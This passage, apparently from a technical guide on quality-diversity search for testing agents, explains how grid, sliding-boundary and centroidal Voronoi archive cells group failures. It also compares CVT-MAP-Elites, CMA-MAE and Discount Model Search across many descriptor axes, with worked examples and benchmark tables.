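Placing the boundaries one axis at a time equalises the number of results in each column and in each row, but not in each cell. If the two axes are independent, the results spread evenly over the cells, and 800 failures fill about 346 cells of a 20 by 20 grid, by the earlier formula. If lateral offset always rises with speed, all 800 lie along the diagonal and fill 20 cells. Most real descriptors fall between these cases. In Hearthstone, for example, a deck with a very low average mana cost contains almost only low-cost cards, so its costs cannot vary much, and no choice of boundaries will fill the corner of the map where the average is low and the variance is high.

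Sliding boundaries can also coincide when an axis has few distinct values. If half of a car's failures happen on roads with exactly three turns, at least two of the four boundaries between five intervals will fall on 3. The interval between them has no width, so its cells can never fill. One interval per value works better for whole-number axes.

### When to use the method and what to save

Sliding boundaries suit a tester who does not know the range of an axis or who expects most results to lie close together at one end. Time to collision, for example, may be under two seconds in most failures and a minute in a few. The method gives the same cells whether the tester records the time or its logarithm, because it uses only the order of the results. The simulator glitch described earlier would only extend the top interval.

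For a search aimed at rare faults, a compromise is to compute the percentage marks once, from a pilot that includes a short search, and then keep the boundaries fixed. The tester can also merge any interval narrower than the spread of one fault's repeated failures. Fixed boundaries give each cell the same meaning from the first run to the last, though they still depend on what the pilot found.

Whichever version a tester uses, the final boundaries should be recorded with the archive, because a label such as "speed interval 3" can't be interpreted without them. The full log matters more than it does for a fixed grid. It should list the scenario, descriptor and severity of every run, in the order they ran, so that the tester can reconstruct the cells at any point in the search.

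## Building and using Voronoi cells

A Voronoi tessellation lets the tester choose the number of cells directly, whereas on a grid that number depends on how many intervals each axis has, whether the boundaries are fixed or sliding. The tester places *k* points, called centres, in the descriptor space, and each failure belongs to the cell of its nearest centre. The boundary between two neighbouring cells runs halfway between their centres. The archive otherwise works as it does on a grid, with one elite per cell.

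Centres scattered at random give cells of very uneven size. In a centroidal Voronoi tessellation (CVT), every centre lies at the mean of the points in its cell, which spreads the centres evenly and makes the cells similar in size. Randomly placed centres rarely meet this condition, so a program has to move them until they do.

### Finding the centres

CVT-MAP-Elites, a version of MAP-Elites that robotics researchers introduced in 2016, finds its centres by random sampling:

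1. Draw *k* random points in the descriptor space as starting centres.
2. Draw many more random points, called samples.
3. Assign each sample to its nearest centre.
4. Move each centre to the mean of the samples assigned to it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the centres stop moving.

This is standard *k*-means clustering, applied to generated points instead of data. It runs once, before the search, and needs no simulations. The developers used a million samples to place 5,000 centres in one experiment (200 per cell) and 100,000 samples to place 10,000 centres in another (10 per cell).

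Each round compares every sample with every centre on every axis. With a million samples, 5,000 centres and 1,000 axes, that is 5 trillion operations. The developers found that thousands of centres need not settle precisely, so a tester can stop after a fixed number of rounds. But stopping early can move a failure from one cell to another. Suppose *k* is 2, the samples fill the square of the ten invented failures evenly, and the starting centres are at (0.2, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.5), with speed given first. The boundary between the cells starts at speed 0.4, and each round moves it half of the remaining way to 0.5:

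| Rounds | Boundary (speed) | B1 (speed 0.48) and B2 (speed 0.52) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | same cell |
| 1 | 0.45 | same cell |
| 2 | 0.475 | same cell |
| 3 | 0.4875 | different cells |
| many | 0.5 | different cells |

During the search, the program has to find the nearest centre for each new result. It can calculate all *k* distances, which for 10,000 centres and two axes takes far less time than almost any simulation. A *k*-d tree is faster because it sorts the centres by repeatedly splitting the space in two, so a search among 10,000 centres takes about 13 steps plus some checking of neighbours. This advantage disappears with many axes because the tree has to check nearly every centre, as Tjanaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces*. They split the lookups among eight parallel processes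 when the descriptor had ten or more axes.

### Two seeds, two tessellations

The starting centres and the samples come from a random number generator, so a different seed usually gives a different tessellation. In the example above, starting centres at (0.5, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.6) would have settled one above the other instead of side by side. Both tessellations are centroidal and equally good by the method's criterion, but they group the ten failures differently.

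| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Final centres | (0.25, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.75) |
| Boundary | speed 0.5 | lateral offset 0.5 |
| B1 and B2 (same fault) | split | merge |
| A2 and C1 (different faults) | split | merge |
| Elites | C1, and whichever of A2 and B1 came first | C1 and B1 |

Both archives hold two failures, so the count doesn't show how they differ. With seed 2, all four failures of fault B correctly share a cell, but the failures of fault A share one with C1, which is more severe than any of them.

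Larger tessellations have the same problem. With many cells on two axes, a CVT consists mostly of near-regular hexagons, and changing the seed moves them much as shifting a grid moves its squares. Let *w* be the square root of a cell's area, so that a square cell of that area would be *w* wide. For two failures a distance *d* apart, averaged over all positions and directions of the hexagons:

chance of sharing a cell ≈ 1 − 1.185 *d*/*w* + 0.19 (*d*/*w*)²

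The number 1.185 is the perimeter of a hexagon of area 1, divided by π, and the last term corrects for the corners. The formula holds when *d* is less than about 0.6 *w*. With cells the size of those in the 5 by 5 grid, A4 and D1 share a cell with probability 0.74, so about one seed in four would separate them. A1 and A4 share a cell with probability 0.46. With the randomly shifted grid, these probabilities are 0.72 and 0.44.

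On two axes, hexagons have only 7% less boundary than squares of the same area, so the choice between them hardly affects how often two close failures land in different cells. The direction from one failure to the other matters more, because a square grid is 41% more likely to separate two close failures that lie diagonally from each other than two that lie along an axis, whereas a CVT has no preferred direction.

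A tester comparing two searches should therefore give them the same centres. Tjanaka and colleagues used one set of centres for every run of every algorithm on a given problem. Software can do this without the user noticing. In the *cvt archive* module of the dignea software library, the user sets *k*, the range of each axis and the number of samples, and the seed defaults to 42. Ten runs with the default seed share one tessellation, so the variation among their counts does not include the effect of changing the seed.

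It is safest to save the centres, since the seed alone does not determine them. *Centroidal Voronoi Tessellation Datasets*, a collection of ready-made sets of centres, distinguishes its sets by the seed, the method of choosing the starting centres, the sampling method, and the numbers of samples and rounds.

### Mazes and damaged robots

CVT-MAP-Elites is designed for descriptors with many axes, where a grid needs too much memory. Its first experiment used a simulated wheeled robot in an arena 1,000 units square, with walls around a goal at the centre. A small neural network set the speed of the robot's two motors from the distances to nearby walls and the rough direction of the goal. The shortest descriptor held only the robot's final position (two axes), and the longest held 500 positions along its path (1,000 axes). Each method had 30 runs of 200,000 evaluations for each descriptor.

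The grids had 71 intervals per axis for the two-axis descriptor, 3 for ten axes and 2 for twenty. A grid with two intervals on each of fifty axes would have needed 4,096 terabytes just to list its cells. The Voronoi archive had 5,000 cells in every case. The table gives the median coverage and the approximate number of elites calculated from it.

| Axes | Grid cells | Grid coverage | Grid elites | Voronoi coverage | Voronoi elites |
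|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,041 | 72% | 3,600 | 73% | 3,650 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 9% | 5,300 | 46% | 2,300 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.5% | 5,200 | 40% | 2,000 |
| 50 | – | – | – | 38% | 1,900 |
| 250 | – | – | – | 36% | 1,800 |
| 1,000 | – | – | – | 36% | 1,800 |

With twenty axes, the Voronoi archive has 80 times the grid's coverage but fewer than half as many elites. Coverage, elite count and QD score all depend on the number of cells, so none of them shows which archive is better. The archives also use different descriptors, so even equal counts would not measure the same thing.

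The developers instead compared the methods by how useful their stored solutions were in settings the search had not seen. They made 16 altered mazes by blocking paths so that each had a single route to the goal, then measured how close the best controller in each archive came to the goal. In most mazes the median distance was under 2 units for every method and descriptor. In the two hardest, where the robot had to turn almost a full circle one way and then the other, it was under 10 units, the robot's radius. The maze results therefore don't favour either method, though they show that a Voronoi archive can work with 1,000 axes.

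In the altered mazes, 2% of elites ended within 20 units of the goal for both the grid and the Voronoi archive with two axes. With twenty axes, the share was 2% for the grid and 3% for the Voronoi archive. The two-axis descriptor merges all routes that end at the same place, so an archive that uses it keeps only one of them.

The second experiment used a simulated six-legged robot with 36 controller settings, scored by how far it walked forward in five seconds. After the search, the developers tested the stored gaits on six damaged versions of the robot, each missing a different leg. Each method had 20 runs of about 15 million evaluations, and the Voronoi archive had 10,000 cells. The speeds below are medians for the best gait, in metres per second, and those for the damaged robot are averaged over the six versions.

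| Descriptor | Grid cells | Intact: grid | Intact: Voronoi | Damaged: grid | Damaged: Voronoi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 axes: share of time each leg touches the ground | 15,625 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 12 axes: timing of each joint | 531,441 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 24 axes: timing and size of each joint's swing | 16,777,216 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 36 axes: all controller settings | – | – | 0.44 | – | 0.32 |

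The grid's speed fell by more than half between 6 and 12 axes, while the Voronoi archive's speed barely changed. The developers attribute this to weak selection on very fine grids. The 24-axis grid had more cells than the search had evaluations, so few solutions had to compete.

The results are better evidence for controlling the number of cells than for Voronoi cells themselves. With six axes, where the two archives were closest in size, the grid did at least as well. On the damaged robots, 21.3% of the grid's elites could walk at 0.2 metres per second or faster, compared with 13.3% of the Voronoi archive's. The developers think the Voronoi archive needed more cells to match the grid. With 12 axes, a grid with two intervals per axis would have had 4,096 cells and been a fairer comparison than the one with 531,441, but the developers didn't report testing it. With 24 axes, any grid that divides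 every axis has at least 16.8 million cells.

A tester can evaluate a failure archive by rerunning its elites on a modified version of the agent and checking which still fail. If the archive holds only variations on one fault, repairing that fault may leave almost no elites that still fail.

### What the user still has to choose

**The number of cells.** If the aim is to count failures, *k* can be calculated from the widths worked out for a grid. In a regular hexagon of area 1, the two farthest points are 1.24 apart, so each cell's area can be at most about 0.65 *g*² to guarantee that failures a distance *g* apart never share a cell. When *g* is 0.2 on both axes, this takes about 39 cells, compared with 25 in a 5 by 5 grid. Real cells are less regular, so it is better to use a few more. The guarantee also holds for failures whose difference is spread over both axes, which may share a cell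 in a grid with intervals 0.2 wide.

The maze experiments with CVT-MAP-Elites also compared values of *k* of 5, 50, 500 and 5,000 cells. The best controller improved as *k* rose, though the difference between 500 and 5,000 was not significant. The share of elites that ended fairly near the goal was highest with 50 cells.

In tests on a six-legged robot with a six-axis descriptor, the number of cells ranged from 10 to 100,000. Ten cells were enough to find a fast gait for the intact robot but gave the worst results after damage, while 10,000 gave the best. With 100,000 cells, the best gait for the intact robot was significantly slower. By analogy, a few cells should be enough to find one severe failure of an agent, but a tester who wants failures that remain after a repair will need many more.

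The samples determine where the centres go, so they should cover the descriptor values that can occur. In the maze experiment, the robot moved at most 2 units per time step, so drawing each position on a path at random from the whole arena would have given centres that no robot could reach. The developers instead picked one time step, such as step 42, and drew a position within 84 units of the start. They then picked another, such as step 23, and drew a position that the robot could have passed through on the way. They repeated this until the path was complete.

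If the region where the centres are placed is too large, some cells can never fill. If it is too small, failures outside it still go to the nearest centre, so the outer cells are open-ended, like the edge cells of a grid that clips outliers.

A tester can also draw the samples from the failures found in a pilot run, which puts more centres where the run found more. The centres crowd together less than sliding boundaries do. On two axes with many cells, an area with 100 times the density of samples gets about 10 times the density of centres. But rare failures far from the rest still fall into wide cells.

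A grid user sets the interval width on each axis separately, but Voronoi cells depend on distances that combine all the axes, so the units matter. Suppose a tester records speed from 0 to 200 km/h and lateral offset from 0 to 2 metres, and places 25 centres without rescaling. The centres settle in a single row along the speed axis, about 8 km/h apart, so two cars at the same speed always share a cell, even if one strayed 0.1 metres and the other 1.9.

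Doubling the scale of one axis narrows the cells along it and, because the number of cells stays the same, widens them along the other axis. With two axes, each change is by a factor of about 1.4, so doubling the speed scale would turn 25 cells that were 0.2 wide on both axes into cells about 0.14 wide in speed and 0.28 in offset. In the example with two centres, doubling the speed scale would make nearly every seed divide the square by speed, because any slight tilt in a boundary that divides it by offset would grow with each round. The simplest remedy is to divide each axis by the smallest difference on it that would change the repair, *g*, before placing the centres, so that a distance of 1 means the same on every axis.

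The distance from a failure to a cell's centre is usually Euclidean, or straight-line. The developers also tried a function that adds the square roots of the differences on the axes and squares the sum, which penalises differences spread over several axes. Suppose a failure differs from one centre by 0.1 in speed alone, and from another by 0.05 in each of speed and offset. The Euclidean distances are 0.1 and 0.07, so the failure belongs to the second centre. With the other function they are 0.1 and 0.2, so it belongs to the first.

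Changing the function made no significant difference to the results in the altered mazes or on the damaged robots, and gave a slightly faster best gait on the intact robot. These tests measured how good the stored solutions were, so they don't show how the choice would affect a count of failures.

### Centres taken from a dataset

Random samples are of little use when the descriptor is something like an image, because random pixels look like static. Tjanaka and colleagues therefore used the items of a dataset as centres. A photograph can define a cell, and the user doesn't have to invent a numerical axis for whatever it shows. The paper calls the resulting Voronoi tessellations CVTs, although the centres generally don't lie at the means of their cells.

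In their first test, the search arranged 30 triangles into a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, so the descriptor had 784 numbers. The centres were 1,000 images from either MNIST (handwritten digits) or Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes). The distance was Euclidean, and the score measured how closely the picture matched its centre.

In another test, the search varied the input to a face generator to produce images of hikers suited to different landscapes. The cell centres were 10,000 landscape photographs. Pixel distances between a face and a mountain would mean little, so Tjanaka and colleagues compared images using CLIP, a neural network that converts images and text into vectors that lie close together when their content is related. The score combined how well the face matched the words "A photo of the face of a hiker" with how well it matched its landscape, minus a penalty for inputs outside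 the generator's normal range.

The table shows the mean coverage for three of the search methods.

| Search | Digits (1,000 cells) | Clothes (1,000 cells) | Hikers (10,000 cells) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount Model Search, the paper's own method | 99.84% | 72.28% | 3.77% |
| CMA-MAE | 99.48% | 63.92% | 1.56% |
| MAP-Elites (line) | 98.86% | 56.68% | 7.49% |

All the methods nearly filled the archive of digits. Tjanaka and colleagues suggest this was easy because the digits look alike, so pictures that differ only slightly can fill different cells. A dataset of failures with many near-copies would have the same effect. If 50 of the accident reports a tester uses as cell centres describe the same kind of crash, one fault could fill 50 cells.

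When the centroids come from a dataset of real failures, every cell in a failure search corresponds to something the tester cares about. One cell can hold the failures most like the accident in report 37, for example, and no cells go to descriptor values unlike those of any real failure. Collecting a suitable dataset can take considerable work, though, and kinds of failure missing from it get no cells of their own.

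Nearest-centre lookup puts every failure in a cell, even if the failure is unlike anything in the dataset, which can make coverage misleading. In the hikers example, MAP-Elites (line) filled the most cells, but Tjanaka and colleagues found that it did so with inputs far outside the range on which the generator had trained. Its QD score was −51,827, or about −69 per elite, whereas a valid image scores between 0 and 1.

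Including the match in the score, as Tjanaka and colleagues did, favours results that resemble their centres, but the elite may then not be the most severe failure in its cell. Suppose the score is the average of severity and match. A failure with severity 0.6 and match 0.9 scores 0.75 and replaces one with severity 0.8 and match 0.6, which scores 0.7. A tester who wants the worst failure in each cell should record the match separately from the score.

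Voronoi cells would not sort the ten invented failures correctly even if the tester had a dataset with one failure from each of the four faults and used those failures as centres (A2, B1, C1 and D1). A4 is 0.063 from A2 and 0.045 from D1, so it falls in D1's cell and, being more severe, replaces D1. The archive then holds four elites, but two come from fault A and none from fault D.

The archive also loses E, the fifth fault from the previous section. Its failure, at speed 0.70 and offset 0.15, lies 0.21 from C1 and farther from the other centres, so it joins C1's cell and loses to C1. The tester could detect this by logging each failure's distance to its centre, because 0.21 is well above the largest distance among the other failures, 0.15 for B4. The tester can set a limit on that distance and review the failures beyond it by hand, or use an archive that adds a new centre when a failure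 lies too far from the existing ones.

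## What happens to cells when there are many descriptor axes

In the invented example, a third axis for braking could separate faults A and D, which speed and lateral offset could not. But with each extra axis, the tester must accept either more cells or larger ones. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) describes both options. In a grid with a fixed interval width, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of axes. A Voronoi archive fixes the number of cells, so the volume of each cell grows exponentially instead.

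With *b* intervals on each of *d* axes, a grid has *b*^*d* cells, so ten intervals on ten axes make ten billion. If the tester instead fixes the number of cells at *M*, and every axis runs from 0 to 1, an average cell has a volume of 1/*M*. A cube with that volume has the side length:

side = *M*^(−1/*d*)

| Axes | Cells if each is 0.1 wide | Side length if there are 10,000 equal cells |
|---|---|---|
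| 2 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 1 million | 0.22 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.40 |
| 20 | 10^20 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 10^50 | 0.83 |

On fifty axes, a cell in an archive of 10,000 is as wide as a cube that spans 83% of every axis.

### Fixed width: nearly every failure gets its own cell

Suppose a search finds 800 failures scattered evenly over the descriptor space. With cells 0.1 wide, they fill all 100 cells on two axes. On six axes, they nearly always fill 799 or 800 of the million cells. On ten axes, the chance that at least two share a cell is about 1 in 30,000, so the archive almost always keeps all 800 failures.

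Real failures cluster, but clustering helps less with each added axis. The chance that two failures share a cell is the product of the chances that they share an interval on each axis, so small differences on many axes make them likely to fall in different cells. In the table, cells are 0.1 wide and the two failures differ by 0.02 on every axis. The last column shows a fault whose failures spread over 0.05, half a cell, on every axis. This range touches 1.5 intervals on average on one axis, so it touches 1.5^*d* cells on average on *d* axes.

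| Axes | Chance that the two failures share a cell | Share of a cell within 5% of its width from a face | Cells that the fault's range touches, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 19% | 2.3 |
| 6 | 26% | 47% | 11 |
| 10 | 11% | 65% | 58 |
| 20 | 1% | 88% | 3,325 |

A single fault can't fill more cells than it has failures, but on ten axes, 50 failures from one fault could easily fill several dozen cells and look like several dozen distinct faults.

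The chance in the second column falls partly because two failures that differ by 0.02 on every axis are farther apart when there are more axes. If the straight-line distance stays at its two-axis value of 0.028 and is spread evenly across the axes, the chance still falls, but more slowly, to 39% on ten axes and 27% on twenty.

The third column matters when a failure is rerun. A point is at least 5% of a cell width from every face only if it lies in the middle 90% of the cell on every axis, which happens with probability 0.9^*d*. With ten axes, about two thirds of a cell is closer than that to a face, so moving a failure there by 5% of a cell width on one axis can put it in a different cell. If the simulator is slightly random, the same scenario can then count as a different failure each time it runs.

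The search also becomes less effective, since a failure with no competitors in its cell keeps its place however mild it is. Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret introduced CVT-MAP-Elites in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites Algorithm* (2016). They argue that this weak selection would make grids with many axes ineffective even if computers had enough memory, and note that researchers had used MAP-Elites only with two to six axes.

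If a grid should have no more cells than the search has failures, the number of failures limits the number of axes. With 800 failures, a grid can have two axes with ten intervals each, four with five intervals (625 cells), six with three (729) or nine with two (512). These are upper limits, because one cell per failure still leaves little competition within cells. Axes can have different numbers of intervals, so adding braking as an axis with two intervals, gentle and hard, only doubles the number of cells.

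### Fixed number of cells: large cells that still split

If the number of cells is fixed, the obvious danger of adding axes is that different kinds of failure end up in the same cell. A descriptor with twenty axes has 2^20, or 1,048,576, corners, which are the points where every value is either 0 or 1. Each corner is a different combination of extremes, such as fast, braking hard and on a dry road. In an archive of 10,000 cells, the average cell holds about 105 corners wherever the tester places the centres, and it keeps only one failure for all of them.

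Failures from the same fault can also land in different cells even when the cells are large, because each axis adds boundaries that can separate them. In the next table, the 10,000 cells are cubes with the side lengths above, in a randomly shifted grid. The first pair of failures comes from one fault and differs by 0.02 on every axis. The second pair comes from two faults and differs on only one axis, by 0.2, which is enough to need a different repair.

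| Axes | Same fault: chance of sharing a cell | Different faults: chance of sharing a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 56% | 7% |
| 10 | 60% | 50% |
| 20 | 53% | 68% |
| 50 | 30% | 76% |

With 10,000 cells, the archive handles these two pairs fairly well on six axes. On ten axes it hardly distinguishes between them, and on twenty or more it is more likely to merge the pair it should separate. The exact figures would differ in a CVT because its Voronoi cells are not cubes.

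Adding cells to make each one smaller is resource-intensive. Halving the width of every cell on ten axes multiplies the number of cells by 1,024, from 10,000 to about 10 million. Large cells, like those in coarse grids, also make the search discard small steps toward unexplored regions. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) calls searching effectively within large, high-dimensional cells a persistent challenge.

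### Distances that become alike

A Voronoi archive assigns each failure to the nearest centre, which works only if some centres are clearly nearer than others. With many axes, distances between random points become nearly equal, an effect called distance concentration. For two random points whose values lie between 0 and 1 on every axis, the average squared difference per axis is 1/6, so the typical distance is about √(*d*/6) on *d* axes. The standard deviation of the distance stays near 0.25, so it falls from 48% of the average distance on two axes to 19% on ten, 8% on fifty and 2% on a thousand.

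The practical problem is that a meaningful difference on one axis can disappear among chance differences on the others. Take a failure and two centres, one from the same fault and one from another fault. The faults differ by 0.5 in braking, and every other axis varies at random and has nothing to do with either fault. The centre from the other fault has an extra 0.25 (0.5²) in its squared distance. The random axes each add a number of their own to both squared distances, and the difference between the two sums has a standard deviation of about 0.26 × √*n* for *n* such axes. By the normal approximation, the failure lands with the correct centre in the following shares of cases:

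| Irrelevant axes | Assigned to the correct fault |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 9 | 63% |
| 19 | 59% |
| 49 | 55% |

Random guessing would achieve 50%. Adding axes in case they prove useful can therefore make faults harder to tell apart in an archive, even though the descriptor still contains all the information it had before.

Changing the distance measure sometimes helps. In *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*, Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025) evolved opposing sides of several games, including a battle between two armies and a wrestling match between soft robots. They built descriptors from video of each match rather than designing them by hand. They put frames through CLIP, a network that turns images into vectors, and joined the results into a descriptor with 2,560 axes. They compared descriptors by cosine similarity, which measures the angle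 between them, reasoning that Euclidean distance becomes less informative as axes are added. However, if all the vectors have the same length, the two measures rank the cell centres identically.

Anne and colleagues also point out that with so many axes a user can hardly predict what fraction of the space the results will cover, which makes it hard to choose the number of cells for a CVT spread over the whole space. If too many cells are within reach, competition is weak and the elites are poor, but if too few are, competition removes the variety. The next section describes how they avoided a fixed set of centres.

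### When failures occupy only a few dimensions

The random points above vary independently on every axis, but real descriptors rarely do. Suppose a tester records a car's speed at ten moments, a tenth of a second apart. The descriptor has ten axes, but a car can't change its speed much in a second, so the ten values are nearly equal and all the failures lie close to a line. The distance between two failures is about √10 times their difference in speed, so sorting by distance gives nearly the same order as sorting by difference in speed. Such data have an intrinsic dimension of one, meaning that one number is enough to locate a failure. How much distances concentrate depends on the intrinsic dimension, not the number of axes.

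But the centres must lie where the failures do. If the tester spread 10,000 centres evenly over the ten-axis space, most would be far from the line and their cells would stay empty, while all the failures would fall into a few other cells. Placing 100 centres along the line would separate the failures much better. For the same reason, CVT-MAP-Elites drew its centres from paths that the robot could have followed in the maze experiments with 1,000 axes.

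Tjanaka and colleagues rely on this idea when they use a dataset's images as centres. They assume that most high-dimensional data lie on a low-dimensional surface (the manifold hypothesis). Their archive of handwritten digits filled almost completely, although its descriptor had 784 axes.

A tester can estimate the intrinsic dimension from the log of a pilot run by counting the failures within some distance of a given failure, then those within twice that distance. If the failures lie evenly on a surface of dimension *D*, the second count is about 2^*D* times the first, so a ratio near 4 suggests two dimensions and a ratio near 32 suggests five. The test needs many failures, since a log of 800 cannot produce the ratio of 1,024 expected for ten dimensions. Covering a surface about 1 unit across with cells 0.1 wide takes roughly 10^*D* centres, which is 100 for two dimensions and 100,000 for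 five.

Low intrinsic dimension makes distances usable, but they may still not reflect how the faults differ. If failures vary mostly in speed while the faults differ mostly in braking, a failure's nearest centre will be the one with the most similar speed.

### Distortion

Large cells do the most harm where many different inputs produce similar descriptors. Tjanaka and colleagues call this distortion, meaning that large areas of the solution space map to a small region of the descriptor space. In their example, images of hikers may be easy to find for warm weather and hard to find for cold weather. In a driving test, thousands of different scenes might all lead to a mild rear-end collision at medium speed.

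Distortion also occurs with few axes, but the cells are then small enough that similar descriptors can still fall in different cells. With many axes, similar descriptors are more likely to share a cell, as Tjanaka and colleagues illustrate on the project's website. This is a particular problem for CMA-MAE, which guides its search with a threshold stored in each cell. Two candidates with the same score in the same cell receive the same improvement value, even if one is much closer to unexplored regions.

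To measure the effect, the researchers ran CMA-MAE on the linear projection benchmark with two and ten descriptor axes. Each solution was a list of 100 numbers, so each axis was the sum of 50 numbers when there were two axes and 10 numbers when there were ten. Both archives had 10,000 cells, arranged as a 100 by 100 grid for two axes and a CVT for ten. In each iteration CMA-MAE drew 540 candidates, and the researchers counted how many different cells these landed in.

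At the start, many candidates landed in cells of their own. The number of distinct cells then fell in both versions as the search moved into regions with more distortion. With ten axes it fell to about 30, an average of 18 candidates per cell, so the ranking meant to guide the search used thresholds from about 30 cells instead of 540.

### A learned threshold instead of one per cell

Fontaine and Nikolaidis had suggested using more cells when distortion is a problem, but they tested this only with two axes. Tjanaka and colleagues reason that ever finer cells would approach a smooth function, and so they learn a smooth function directly. Their method, Discount Model Search, trains a small neural network that takes a descriptor and returns a threshold, which they call a discount value. The search then works as follows:

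1. Train the network to return the lowest possible score at the centres of 1,000 cells, since the archive is empty.
2. Draw 540 candidates from 15 separate CMA-ES searches, run each one, and record its score *f* and its descriptor.
3. Compute each candidate's improvement, which is *f* minus the network's output for that exact descriptor. The 15 searches shift toward the candidates with the largest improvements.
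4. Store candidates in the archive by the usual rule, so that each cell keeps its best.
5. Set a training target for each candidate's descriptor. If *f* is above the network's output *t*, the target is (1 − α)*t* + α*f*, the same update that CMA-MAE applies to a cell. Otherwise the target is *t*.
6. Add the centres of 100 empty cells, with the lowest possible score as their target, and train the network on all of these points. Then return to step 2.

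Suppose two candidates both score 0.9 and land in a cell where CMA-MAE has a threshold of 0.6. Both improve on the threshold by 0.3, so they rank equally. A network might instead return a threshold of 0.65 for the candidate in the crowded part of the cell and 0.5 for the one near an unexplored neighbour. The improvements would then be 0.25 and 0.4, so the search would move toward the second candidate.

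Step 6 was essential. Without the empty cells, training changed the network's output where it had no data, and the network returned high values for regions that no candidate had reached. The search treated those regions as already explored, and coverage dropped. Using 10, 100 or 1,000 empty cells gave similar results.

Discount Model Search uses a network instead of cells to steer the search, but its archive still uses cells for counting. On ten axes these cells are equivalent to cubes 0.40 wide, and failures from different faults in the same cell still compete for one place. A tester gets a log that covers more of the descriptor space but still has to decide how to group its entries.

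### The benchmark results

The table gives coverage on the linear projection with the sphere score, averaged over 20 runs of 5.4 million candidates. All archives had 10,000 cells. Density Descent Search is an earlier method that estimates how densely previous results fill each part of the descriptor space and moves toward the sparse parts, ignoring the score.

| Search | 2 axes | 10 axes | 20 axes | 50 axes |
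|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount Model Search | 95.89% | 89.21% | 95.97% | 87.00% |
| CMA-MAE | 80.95% | 6.95% | 9.13% | 24.21% |
| Density Descent Search | 70.75% | 60.07% | 84.31% | 74.30% |
| MAP-Elites (line) | 60.42% | 29.20% | 65.86% | 55.77% |
| MAP-Elites | 50.76% | 2.35% | 35.62% | 40.89% |

CMA-MAE came second with two axes, but with ten its coverage fell so far that even MAP-Elites (line) covered four times as much. Density Descent Search lost much less coverage than CMA-MAE. Both methods that kept their coverage use a smooth guide instead of a value per cell, which supports the distortion explanation.

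On ten axes with the other two scores, the ranking at the top was the same:

| Search | Rastrigin score | Flat score |
|---|---|---|
| Discount Model Search | 88.19% | 79.82% |
| CMA-MAE | 2.98% | 15.55% |
| Density Descent Search | 59.54% | 60.05% |
| MAP-Elites (line) | 28.04% | 7.58% |
| MAP-Elites | 7.09% | 1.26% |

Some of Discount Model Search's lead over CMA-MAE on ten axes comes from a different restart rule. Discount Model Search restarted each of its 15 searches from a random elite every 100 iterations, whereas CMA-MAE restarted only when CMA-ES's own stopping conditions applied, for example when the distribution had become very narrow. When Tjanaka and colleagues ran Discount Model Search with that default rule, its coverage on the flat score fell from 79.82% to 20.6%, not far above CMA-MAE's 15.55%. The fixed schedule also helped on the other two scores, but less. They report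 no ten-axis run of CMA-MAE with the fixed schedule, so the table doesn't show how much CMA-MAE would have gained from it.

They suspect that without regular restarts the search exploits errors in the network. It can keep producing nearly the same descriptors, moving slightly each time to a point where the network's output is still low, and a space with many axes has far more such points nearby.

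The network's errors may also explain why Discount Model Search and CMA-MAE had nearly equal QD scores on the digit images (952 and 954, not a significant difference). Tjanaka and colleagues speculate that small errors disturb the ranking when the remaining task is to fine-tune solutions, whereas CMA-MAE's stored thresholds are exact.

Training the network takes little time compared with most simulations. On ten axes with the sphere score, a run took 876 seconds with Discount Model Search and 334 with CMA-MAE, a difference of about a tenth of a millisecond per candidate. The number of candidates is a bigger obstacle. At 540 candidates per iteration, a budget of 10,000 simulations would run out before the 19th iteration finished and before the first scheduled restart. None of these benchmarks tests whether the method helps with so few simulations.

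### Coverage that rises as axes are added

With the archive fixed at 10,000 cells, plain MAP-Elites covered 2.35% of it on ten axes, 35.62% on twenty and 40.89% on fifty. Counting each filled cell as a distinct solution, the search found about 235 solutions with ten axes and about 4,089 with fifty. CMA-MAE's coverage also rose from ten axes to fifty. Higher coverage doesn't show that the search becomes easier with more axes, or that there are more kinds of solution to find.

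Vassiliades and colleagues did not use coverage in the maze experiments because it depends on the descriptor, and keeping the number of cells constant does not remove that dependence. If each axis runs from 0 to 1 and the archive has 10,000 cells, a cell is a square 0.01 wide on two axes and the equivalent of a hypercube 0.83 wide on fifty, so filling a cell is a different achievement in each case.

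Tjanaka and colleagues do not explain the rise. It may occur because sums of fewer numbers are less crowded around the middle of each axis, though this is conjecture based on how the benchmark works. The list always has 100 numbers, so each axis sums 50 of them when there are two axes, 10 when there are ten, 5 when there are twenty and 2 when there are fifty. For random lists, the standard deviation of each sum is 8% of the distance from the middle of the axis to its end on two axes, 18% on ten, 26% on twenty and 41% on fifty. The researchers do say that shorter sums mean less distortion.

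This alone would make coverage rise steadily from two axes onward, but it falls sharply between two and ten. The size of the cells could account for that. If the cells were cubes and MAP-Elites added the usual noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5, in every version, the chance that a child lands outside its parent's cell would be roughly:

| Axes | Numbers per axis | Chance of leaving the parent's cell | Coverage of MAP-Elites |
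|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 76% | 50.76% |
| 10 | 10 | 27% | 2.35% |
| 20 | 5 | 43% | 35.62% |
| 50 | 2 | 81% | 40.89% |

As the number of axes grows from two to ten, the cells become so wide that most children stay in their parent's cell. Beyond ten, the chance of crossing a face on any one axis remains about 3%, but a child is more likely to leave the cell because there are more axes on which it can cross. Coverage falls and rises with the chance of leaving. The elites' mean score on ten axes, 0.97 out of 1, also fits this account, since the few elites that MAP-Elites found must have been close to the single best list.

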